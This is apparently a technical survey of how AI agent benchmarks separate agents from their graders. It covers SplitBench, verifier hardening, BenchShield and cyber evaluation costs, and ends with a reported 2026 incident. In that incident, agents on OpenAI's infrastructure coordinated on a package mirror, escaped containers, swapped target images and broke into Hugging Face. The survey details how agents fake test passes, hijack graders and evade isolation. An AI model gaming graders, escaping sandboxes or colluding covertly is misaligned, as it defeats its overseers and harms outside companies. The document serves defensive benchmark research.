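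| Harbor, shared container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Usually the task container | The same container | Tests copied in for grading | Set by each task; default not stated | Model key, if the agent runs inside; any judge's key during grading | Agent's record of its run; score |
| Harbor, separate verifier (DeepSWE v1.1) | Usually the task container | A second container, with the agent's patch applied | Tests in the second container | Set separately for agent and verifier; default not stated | Model key, if the agent runs inside | Agent's record of its run; score |
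| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | Usually the task container | The verifier's container, as an unprivileged user | The same container, behind file permissions | Worker adds no limit of its own | – | Score and result of each check |
| WebArena | A browser | No code; the grader checks answers, some with a language model | Files that the agent's browser could open | – | – | – |
| OSWorld | A desktop machine | Grader reads data from that machine | – | – | – | – |
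| Cybench | – | No code; the agent submits a flag | – | – | – | – |
| CyberGym (Inspect version) | Its own container | Separate containers for the vulnerable and repaired programs | No secret string; the repaired program serves as the reference | Route to the router; internet access not stated | As in Inspect AI | As in Inspect AI |
| ExploitGym | Its own container | A separate container, or a virtual machine for kernel tasks | A new flag on the target | Internal network, plus permitted package and tool sites | – | Full record of the run and the agent's files |

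The cyber designs at the bottom separate the agent from the place where testing happens more consistently than the coding designs do. This may be more because a hacking test needs a boundary for the agent to break through than because the designers distrust agents.

The last column does not show where each log comes from. When an agent program runs inside a Harbor container, Harbor typically builds its transcript of the run from files the program left behind. Inspect makes the model calls itself and can record them as they happen. An agent that controls its container therefore has a better chance of altering Harbor's transcript than Inspect's.

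### What the arrangements cost

If grading happens in the agent's container, the harness starts only one container per attempt, and the tests can examine anything the agent did there, including a server it left running or software it installed. A separate verifier can check only the files that the task author chose to copy. If the task is to set up a web server, those files may not be enough to show that the server works.

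Separation needn't make everything slower. Task authors can install the software that the tests need in the verifier's container beforehand, which Harbor's developers say avoids unreliable downloads during grading. But separation requires more containers, and existing tasks need rewriting. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents move existing tasks to a stricter design, and estimate that the work would have cost a median of about $10 per task at public model prices.

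Running the agents in a large cyber benchmark costs far more than that. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $31,000 for all 898. Each agent attempted each task only once, partly because of the expense. Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to repeat each task and report the spread of results. The standard Terminal-Bench command requests five attempts. Five attempts per task would bring the cost of evaluating GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym to about $155,000.

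Persistent agents cost more to run. Claude Opus 4.7 cost only $3.40 per ExploitGym task because it often decided early that a vulnerability was not exploitable and stopped. Tight time limits also affect strong agents more than weak ones. In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the standard two hours. Mythos Preview's 157 successes within the standard limit therefore underestimate what it could do with more time.

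GPT-5.5 took about 70 minutes per task on average. At that rate, the whole benchmark would take more than six weeks with one agent running at a time, but could take less than a day and a half with 32, the number in one of Harbor's examples. Harbor's documentation describes running agents in parallel as the only viable way to speed up experiments. It also recommends renting cloud sandboxes, because the agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply. But running more sandboxes at once makes more of them depend on the same supporting services, such as a package mirror.

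Storage and computing power add to the cost of running these benchmarks. The full CyberGym dataset takes up 236 gigabytes. Each ExploitGym agent gets four processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory, and the kernel tasks need a new virtual machine for every connection. A large laboratory can cover these costs, but a university group that wants to check a laboratory's published score may not be able to afford a full run.

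The loss of realism is harder to measure. ExploitGym's agents could reach only a few package sites, whereas real attackers have the internet. For the main runs, the team also switched off standard defenses, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. When the team switched them back on for the tasks that agents had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The headline figures therefore come from targets that were easier to exploit than most software in use.

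Strict network controls can distort a task. One of Hawk's stricter settings accepts every connection from the sandbox before checking whether the destination exists, so an agent that scans a machine for open ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic, will see every port as open. METR tells task authors to use a different setting for tasks that require such a scan. Hacking tasks are the most likely to need it, because scanning is among the first things a human attacker would do.

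Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss the most realistic option, testing agents against systems in actual use, much as companies invite researchers to find faults in their live products. They concede that this gives up safety and makes results hard to compare over time. Their compromise is a fixed set of tasks for comparison and a changing set based on recent vulnerabilities. The changing set would also address the problem of tasks becoming outdated, since a vulnerability from 2024 will have public write-ups by 2026, and a newer model may have been trained on them.

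### When the skill under test can defeat the harness

A model that is good at hacking is better equipped to attack the machine that grades it than a model that is good at repairing calendars. Abdelnabi and colleagues base their position paper on this difference. They distinguish inner protections, the constraints that training places on the agent's behavior, from outer protections, the technical limits around it. In their view, current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. Evaluators trust the agent to attack the target and leave the harness alone, even though the task requires the same kind of thinking that would find faults in the harness.

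They recommend isolation enforced by hardware, separate privileges for the agent and the answers, and independent checks that the agent completed the task. Because any such barrier may fail, they also recommend ways to detect failure. One is the canary, a random hidden value placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. If the value appears in an agent's output, evaluators should distrust the score. Another is to monitor the agent's tools, code and file use from outside its environment, so that evaluators have evidence of how it reached a correct answer.

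The criticism of relying on inner protections applies only partly to ExploitGym, which appeared in the same month and has a separate target, a fresh flag, a filtered network and a check on the method. It applies more strongly to the agent's own container. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so an agent practising attacks on Linux kernels is attacking the same kind of software that confines it. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 of the 193 kernel tasks, and on 8 of those 22 with the standard defenses on. These were known flaws in selected versions, and an up-to-date host should be harder to attack. Still, the target is more similar to the barrier in these tasks than anywhere else in the benchmark.

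Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose testing the harness with a fixed budget. Evaluators would tell an agent to break the environment and treat it as secure enough if the agent had failed after spending, say, $10,000. That is almost 300 times what GPT-5.5 spent on an average ExploitGym task, but a full run of the benchmark costs about $31,000. If the separate attempts share a service through which agents can exchange what they learn, the agents could together spend three times the test budget on the same weakness. The test budget should therefore reflect the cost of the whole evaluation whenever the attempts are not independent.

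Evaluators often make the problem worse by deliberately removing a layer of protection. AI companies normally run safety filters that block requests for help with attacks. Wang, Schiller and colleagues used special access programs from OpenAI and Anthropic that turn these filters off for approved security research, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. GPT-5.5 scored 120 without the filters and zero with OpenAI's default filters turned back on. The filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress toward an exploit in the rest.

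There is a good case for testing with the filters off. The zero measures the filter, so a government can't use it to judge how dangerous the model would be if the filter failed. The higher figure also describes a product that some people have, because approved customers in those access programs use the model without the filter. A test that the filters partly block may not measure anything. When Houlamy and colleagues tried to attack the original graders of two coding benchmarks, safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, leaving too few uninterrupted attempts to support a general conclusion.

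Even without the filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, because refusals learned in training remain in the model. The permissive score may therefore understate what the model can do. But the models accepted the great majority of tasks, so evaluators can't count on those refusals to protect the harness.

The objection to permissive testing is that the agent might get out. A filter that blocks the development of exploits against the target would probably also block some exploits against the harness, so without it, containing the agent depends more on the outer protections. According to Siddik, OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation on ExploitGym tasks ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, and its network access went through an internal package proxy and cache. Siddik cautions that the available evidence doesn't establish this as general practice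 among evaluators. In that evaluation, though, keeping the agents away from other people's computers depended largely on the sandbox and the proxy.

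## Keeping the expected answers and the verdict out of the agent's reach

Running the tests in a second container keeps them away from any tools the agent replaced and any processes it started in the first. But a coding benchmark usually has to run the agent's code in the second container, where that code can change the tests or falsely report that they all passed.

### How much a second container helps

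Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to measure the effect of moving the grader into its own container. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to pass the tasks without solving them. It succeeded in 69.9% of attempts when it shared a container with the grader, and in 30.1% when the grader had a separate container that received only the agent's output files. The separation made little difference when the agent could read the grader's source code. It then succeeded in 99.3% of attempts with a shared container and 96.1% with separate ones.

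One task was to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The harness copied the whole project folder into the second container, so an agent could replace the genuine test files with its own. Copying only the repaired file would have prevented this, but that fix is not always enough, because the file the grader needs can itself compromise the grading.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Terminal-Bench 3. The task asked for a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The harness rebuilt the agent's proof from scratch in an isolated environment. But a proof file can also change the checker's settings. The agent used its file to switch off the check that would have rejected an invalid proof, and it received full marks.

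*AutoformBench* (2026), a newer Lean benchmark, describes a stricter procedure. Its harness takes everything except the agent's submission from a trusted copy, confirms that the agent proved the statement it was given, and rechecks accepted proofs with a second, independent program. That program should catch an invalid proof even if a setting disabled the first check. Proofs are a favorable case because software can verify them without relying on anything the agent's code reports. For most other programs, a grader has to run the code and judge the output.

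### SplitBench in seven steps

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench for programs of this kind. It separates running a test from judging the result. A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs on the host machine and holds the expected answers, does the judging. SplitBench treats the whole environment that runs the agent's code as if the agent controlled it.

Their example is a task from DeepSWE in which the agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that its users can take every second character of a string. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` must yield "ace". The original benchmark keeps the expression, the expected value and the comparison in one test file, which runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench grades the same task in seven steps:

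1. The agent works in its own environment on the source code of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS scripts. It can try out any expressions it likes. The tests and their expected values, including "ace", are with the Oracle.
2. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed in the interpreter's folder, but leaves out test files and compiled programs. The Oracle is still the only part that holds the expected value.
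3. SplitBench copies the collected files onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there. Nothing in this test environment contains the expected value, unless the agent guessed it and wrote it into the code.
4. The Oracle sends over the test expressions without their answers. The agent's code can now see that it has to evaluate `"abcdef"[::2]`, but not what the Oracle expects.
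5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out. If the agent did its job, "ace" now exists in the test environment because the interpreter worked it out.
6. SplitBench checks the size and format of the reply, so that malformed data can't harm the Oracle. It doesn't yet compare the reply with the expected value.
7. The Oracle compares the returned string with its own "ace" and decides whether the test passes.

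SplitBench runs the full task's 109 expressions in four groups. Each group gets a fresh copy of the test environment with no network connection, and SplitBench destroys the copy afterwards. The agent passes only if all four groups pass.

A program can't pass this test just by reporting that it passed, because the Oracle requires values. The agent's code could take over the adapter and make up a reply, but the reply would have to contain the right result for every expression, and the code doesn't receive those expressions until the test runs. For a well-tested task, producing all those results amounts to solving it.

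Some tasks need only part of this procedure. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle can read that file directly, so SplitBench skips the steps that run code.

### The goals and what they rest on

Houlamy and colleagues set four security goals. Mutual isolation means the agent and the grader work in separate environments, and only the agent's finished work passes between them. Verdict integrity means only the grader decides whether the agent passes, even if the agent's code controls the entire test environment or returns data designed to break the grader. Test case isolation keeps one test from affecting another. Access control limits the agent to resources that an explicit policy allows.

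The assumed attacker knows everything about the grading except the hidden test data and a random number that the operator picks for each run. This is a sensible assumption for a public benchmark, whose grading code may well be in a model's training data.

The design also depends on containers enforcing the limits that SplitBench sets, on the benchmark's authors writing tests that check the right thing, and on SplitBench's own components, such as the one that reads the adapter's replies, being free of serious flaws. The team counts any attack on those components as a legitimate test of the design.

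### Converting two existing benchmarks

The team tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and succeeded with 180. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading of each task, and another looked for ways to cheat the new version. The median task took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. All 180 would have cost about $3,000. These figures omit the coordinating agents and some later corrections.

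The second agent was essential, raising problems with 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them. In 67 tasks, at least one problem concerned security. Even a simple conversion, such as the one for the ABS task, leaves room for mistakes because its adapter has about 300 lines of code and its Oracle about 260.

Fourteen of the 22 tasks that failed to convert, all from Terminal-Bench, conflict with SplitBench's design. Five need special privileges or changes to system folders, and two put their result somewhere SplitBench can't collect it. Three require a running process, such as a server, which stops when the agent's environment does. Four set a speed target, but a speed measured in an environment the agent's code controls can't be trusted. The other eight failed for practical reasons. For example, four were too large, and in two the benchmark's own solution failed its tests.

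A stricter grader is useful only if it still recognizes honest work. The team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks normally, then ran the original grader and SplitBench on the same files. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last disagreement involved a program that passed or failed depending on timing.

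The 98.7% agreement figure is slightly high because it excludes seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly rejected without grading. They contained a type of file link that two conversions don't accept. Counting those attempts as disagreements lowers the figure to 98.2%. Both figures also exclude five tasks that depend on something a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a server the agent left running.

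The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks to test their own conversions. The graders in the original benchmarks, which evaluators were using, accepted more than half of them (230), including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of fixing it. SplitBench accepted none, but the team admitted a conversion only once it rejected all the attacks written for it, so this is less informative than the original graders' failures.

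The separation is also incomplete in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, where SplitBench still accepts the test software's own report on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Many DeepSWE tasks have hundreds or thousands of these tests, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. An agent could forge the report to hide that it had broken an existing feature. Forging the report alone would not pass the task, because the Oracle judges the new feature by its output.

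### Attacks by an agent that can read the grader

In a harder test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it. For each task, the agent made one attempt with a description of SplitBench's design and another with both the description and the task's grading code, but it never had the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the table shows the outcomes of the rest.

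| Outcome | Agent had the design | Agent also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the task's own tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only published answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required program | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

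Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. In one task, the agent must count the tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so an agent passed by submitting every number below ten million. Two other tasks accept a one-pixel image in place of a full picture. SplitBench has these faults because it keeps each task's original tests. The original graders also passed 40 of the 47 submissions. The weak tests affect 34 tasks, almost a fifth of those converted.

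The three faked programs are harder to classify. In one, the agent had to make a library reject dangerous input. Instead of repairing the library, it wrote code that took over the adapter and reported a rejection whenever the input looked dangerous. Houlamy and colleagues attribute this to a general limit of judging a program by its output. But the takeover was possible because the adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so one could also count these cases as failures of the design. The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the agent had written them to deceive SplitBench's adapter.

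In one of the two conversion errors, a comment in the Oracle's code revealed the answer to the chess task, and the reviewing agent had missed it. The team recommends that a person check every conversion unless the benchmark's maintainers run a similar attack campaign.

The zero in the last row covers the grading procedure but not the barriers around it. The agent's instructions ruled out escaping the container and attacking the programs that control its network access, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The team reviewed those barriers by reading their code. The agent also had only one attempt per task at each level, and it might find an exploit if it had a hundred.

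The same agent also attacked the original graders. Its safeguards stopped most of those attempts early, but 71 of the 96 that finished passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions.

### Repairing the grader instead

Zeng and colleagues took a cheaper approach, which leaves the verdict in the container that runs the agent's code. They moved the grader to its own container, then had one agent attack it and another repair it for up to 15 rounds. Both agents used GPT-5.6-Luna, which is weaker than the models they later tested the graders against. Each repaired grader had to accept solutions already known to be honest, and a fresh agent still had to be able to solve the task. The repairs cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task.

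The Astropy task shows why one round of attack and repair isn't enough. The repairing agent first restricted the transfer to the file that needed fixing. The attacker then disabled a function that the tests used to compare results. When the repairing agent wrote a new comparison function, the attacker overwrote it. In later attacks, the attacker invented answers, skipped tests or ended the test run early, and each attack led to another repair. In the final evaluation of this task, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts.

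Across the 102 tasks, hardening cut Opus 5's attack success rate from 30.1% to 12.1% when it couldn't read the grader, and from 96.1% to 63.1% when it could. More than half of the latter drop came in the first two rounds. Opus 5's honest success rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% on the original tasks to 91.2% after hardening. Without the checks on honest solutions, the attack success rate with access to the grader would have been 57.5%, but honest success would have dropped to 71.2%.

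This 63% is not directly comparable with the 25% of attempts that got past SplitBench. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the agent in Zeng's study could read the full test code, which often includes the expected values. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the hardened grader still computes its verdict where the agent's code runs. That fits the results, since each repair blocked one method of attack but left the attacker's code running in the same place as the grader.

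Repair has an advantage for tasks that SplitBench excludes. Zeng and colleagues also hardened 53 tasks from KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips and the grader has to measure speed. They moved the timing outside the process that runs the agent's code, and nearly every attack by agents that couldn't read the graders then failed. Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it had the graders' source code. In one task, the attacker's program returned correct results during the correctness check and worthless ones during the speed measurement.

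### Finding misuse in individual runs

BenchShield looks for misuse so that a benchmark's operators can judge whether a particular score is genuine without rebuilding the benchmark or replacing its grader. Before a run, it examines a task's files for ways an agent could influence its score. During the run, it records evidence from the harness, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from, and language models review the parts that need interpretation.

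Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs, some honest and some deliberate exploits. It reached a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript, the task and the result was right 36% of the time. BenchShield didn't certify any of the 60 exploits as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as exploits. A full check costs $5 to $10 per run, about the same as the one-time cost of converting a task to SplitBench.

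The team also worked out how much each of six common isolation measures would achieve on its own across 178 task packages in which people had confirmed cheating. Running the grader in a separate environment did best, preventing four kinds of problem in 82% to 95% of the packages exposed to them: agents seeing hidden material, agents changing the grader's files, unapproved files entering the grading, and scores coming from an untrusted source. Just hiding the grader's files until grading began achieved most of the improvement on the first problem.

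None of the six measures helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass, or with tests that accept the wrong thing. Both faults appear in the SplitBench results, where an original grader passed five crashed tests, and weak tests accounted for 47 passes. SplitBench handles crashes by counting any error in the test environment as a failure, rather than by isolation.

### Recomputing the answer outside the sandbox

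Other benchmarks have kept the verdict away from the agent's code from the start. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared ordinary and hardened versions of a set of data-processing and programming tasks. In the hardened version, the grader runs outside the sandbox, accepts only strictly formatted output and recomputes the expected results on data the agent hasn't seen. Across 13 models, these changes to the grader, together with write protection for its files, reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 3.8%. Also removing unneeded files, varying intermediate results between runs and verifying each step reduced it to 0.8%. The models completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before hardening.

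These percentages are much lower than the others in this section because nobody told the models to cheat. They also include attempts that earned no credit. The fall to 0.8% therefore shows that agents take fewer shortcuts when fewer are available, but not how well the grader would resist a determined attacker.

MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing its behavior, also compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code, according to Houlamy and colleagues. It has only one type of task, whereas SplitBench can reuse the tests of existing benchmarks. Mareš's 2021 survey of automatic graders for programming contests had already recommended separating the trusted parts from the submitted program and connecting them through a narrow interface. However, contestants submit a single program, while a coding agent hands over a modified environment, and much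 of SplitBench's design deals with reducing that environment to a limited set of files.

### What a trusted grader cannot settle

Hiding the expected answers helps little when the tests are already public, as they are for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to work out which records in a telecom database referred to the same customer. The agent found the project's public files, downloaded the correct groupings and submitted them in the required format. The grader was isolated, but the submission still passed because it was correct. Terminal-Bench gives such runs a score of zero, but only if someone notices what the agent did. As with MLE-bench, preventing this would require unpublished test data.

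Every boundary in SplitBench also depends on its Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw could reach the Oracle and its answers. Houlamy and colleagues assume that operators will keep their systems patched, and note that a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine for each environment, could replace Docker without changing the rest of the design. That assumption is less safe in a cyber evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a container through a kernel flaw that was already public.

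Even with a stronger barrier, an agent could misuse a permitted service, because SplitBench's proxy checks only which site the agent connects to. OpenAI's agents left notes for other runs on a permitted package server and also attacked the server. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a policy based only on destinations would not have prevented either.

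## How a shared package server became a way out of OpenAI's sandboxes

Between April and July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's research infrastructure left notes for each other on a package server they were allowed to use, then attacked it. They used the server to reach the internet and finally to break into another company. Most of the boundaries that failed in those months were part of this server or depended on it.

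OpenAI ran training and evaluation in the same type of environment. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python, sometimes a browser, and a way to install packages. The network rules varied by task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the events, two models took part in the July break-in. The main one was an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual safety filters.

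### The events in order

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the package mirror, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note on the mirror asking for a missing file, and others soon add notes of their own |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror; others misuse a separate web cache |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the mirror |
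| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic overloads the mirror; OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it, which erases the notes |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt mirror and start a new message board on it |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
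| July 19 | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and announces this |

OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, according to its talk at the Black Hat security conference, as reported by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The first set of notes was still on the mirror at that point, so the persistent model, which drove the July events, could use what earlier models had left there.

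### The package mirror

The mirror was OpenAI's own instance of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. OpenAI used it to reduce outside connections and make package installation more reliable. This setup was safe only if agents used the mirror just for packages and nobody could use the mirror's internet connection for anything else.

The first condition failed without a break-in. The agent that lacked a file in May wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" and saved the note on the mirror. Other agents found such notes while exploring the server and added their own. Greenblatt, who investigated the July events with two METR researchers, notes that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. Agents could see which packages other runs were fetching, and some concluded that other agents were using the server.

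The second condition failed on May 26, when agents got the mirror to contact outside addresses for them, partly by using information in the notes.

OpenAI's rebuild in July closed the routes its responders knew about. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. An attempt on July 8 succeeded, and agents later widened this access through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Also on July 8, agents revived the message board by putting messages in folder names instead of files. According to Greenblatt, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

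OpenAI later copied the part of the mirror that held the new board. That part contained about 20 million files and folders, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of shared files. Based on a first inspection, Greenblatt estimates that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary package use. Most of it came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks.

### The shared credential

Agents needed a login to download packages, and OpenAI gave many runs the same one. The login also let agents write to the package mirror, which made sharing it riskier than if it had only allowed downloads. OpenAI says the agents used this write access to build the first message board, without exploiting any vulnerability.

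On June 26, agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn this ordinary login into an administrator's, which let them run the mirror instead of only using it. Over the next eight days they created lasting accounts, installed their own programs on the mirror and shared their results on the board.

Sharing the login also weakened the boundary between runs. OpenAI lists poor attribution of agents' network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, but a login used by many runs makes it harder to tell which run did what. A separate, download-only login for each run would have helped with attribution and kept agents from using the login to write notes.

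OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs during the rebuild. That did not prevent the second message board, because the new mirror accepted some requests without a login. On July 13, agents again gained administrator access through another unknown flaw. A week later, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### The web cache

Some training tasks required browsing, so OpenAI provided a web cache, a service that fetched internet content under central controls. Many websites let visitors log in, upload files and run programs, and agents used the cache to do all three, although its designers seem to have thought of browsing as just reading.

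On May 13, an agent with access to the cache was looking for the same missing file as the agent that had written the note the day before. After several public searches failed, it used a Hugging Face user's login token, which was already exposed online, to keep looking. On May 26, agents found six such tokens and used them to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small program there that relayed requests to other websites. The relay let them reach the web by a route that OpenAI did not control.

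This activity occurred in an unrelated research run, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. Still, agents had used strangers' accounts on Hugging Face more than six weeks before other agents broke into the company's servers. A cache that fetched only public pages and refused to forward login details or uploads would have prevented both the search with a stranger's token and the relay.

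### The sandbox host

The containers ran inside virtual machines, so an agent that escaped its container would still be confined. On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out only by going through the mirror, a server that the controls allowed it to reach and that it could exploit.

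In the more damaging container escape, on July 19, agents that had taken over the mirror used the publicly known kernel flaw to break out of its container and take control of the computer running it. From there they moved through connected systems until they had administrator control of a research cluster, a group of machines OpenAI managed together. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created network entry points that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

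The mirror's designers had apparently treated it as trusted infrastructure, although untrusted agents sent it requests all day. It ran on a machine connected to more valuable systems, so taking over the mirror gave agents a better starting position than escaping from their own sandboxes did.

OpenAI describes the July 19 activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also involved agents from another unreleased model. These agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror readable without a login. They used this stolen material to become administrators, the same access the earlier agents had gained six days before.

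### The benchmark's target images

The mirror also stored container images, the saved copies from which a harness starts its containers. When the harness needed a practice target, it requested the image by name and relied on the mirror to return the one that the benchmark's maintainers had published under that name.

Beginning on July 9, an agent used another unknown flaw to store its own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. If the harness had then started or restarted a target from that image, the agent would have controlled the machine it was supposed to break into. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any run used the false image. If the harness had identified images by a fingerprint of their contents, the substitute would not have matched.

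This was part of a larger project. Greenblatt found that agents had built easier versions of many targets and needed a way to make the harness load them. Some agents agreed to crash their own targets, hoping that a restart would load the easier version, although a failed attempt would almost certainly make them fail their task. The investigators had seen no attempt succeed by July 13.

On July 19, an agent got control of its live target container by another route and replaced the programs that handled connections to it. According to OpenAI's chronology, other agents were connecting to the same points, and about half an hour later a flag was captured with a newly developed exploit, which OpenAI counts as solving the intended task. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

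### The break-in at Hugging Face

The mirror could relay only some types of request, so the agents looked for a more flexible base. On July 9, they took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym. They did not breach Modal's own platform. An agent had hoped to find a solution to its ExploitGym task in the container. It found none, but agents could use the container to work from outside OpenAI.

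On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents then uploaded datasets designed to attack the servers that processed them. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to having high-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

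In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed but that it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. A later company timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face added that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

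Some private data became more widely available. OpenAI describes one agent that put an encrypted copy of a private CyberGym archive in a public dataset, and a GPT-5.6 agent that put a few rows of private data in another public dataset.

OpenAI did not suspect its own agents at first. On July 17, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its breach, and the two companies realized they might be investigating the same incident.

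### How many agents took part

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed the July events from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the roughly 1,200 agents in contact sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 came from OpenAI experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack used the persistent research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

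Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. They asked questions, shared files, divided up work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

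Contact also let the agents do things that a single run could not. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it can't learn on its own what the grader does next. On the board, agents nearing the end of their budgets volunteered to leave behind programs that would report on the grading process after their runs ended. One of these reports revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. Harness designers can usually assume that an agent learns nothing from its own grading, but this assumption depends on keeping runs isolated from each other.

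The team carried out a large but hurried investigation, spending six days at OpenAI and using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dates from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the spread of notes in May, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's cluster and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The team could not question the persistent model, which OpenAI had locked away.

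AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Greenblatt warns that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have been deceptive without the team noticing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

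The team estimates that its data covers a little over 90% of the board's activity, because it could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. The figure of 1,200 agents is therefore fairly reliable. The figure of 700 is less reliable because it depends on an AI classifier's judgment of what counted as taking part, which included preparatory steps such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face logins.

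### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and the outside investigators believe that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, but they emphasize different motives. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Hugging Face also inferred from the logs it recovered that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. Greenblatt, however, concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

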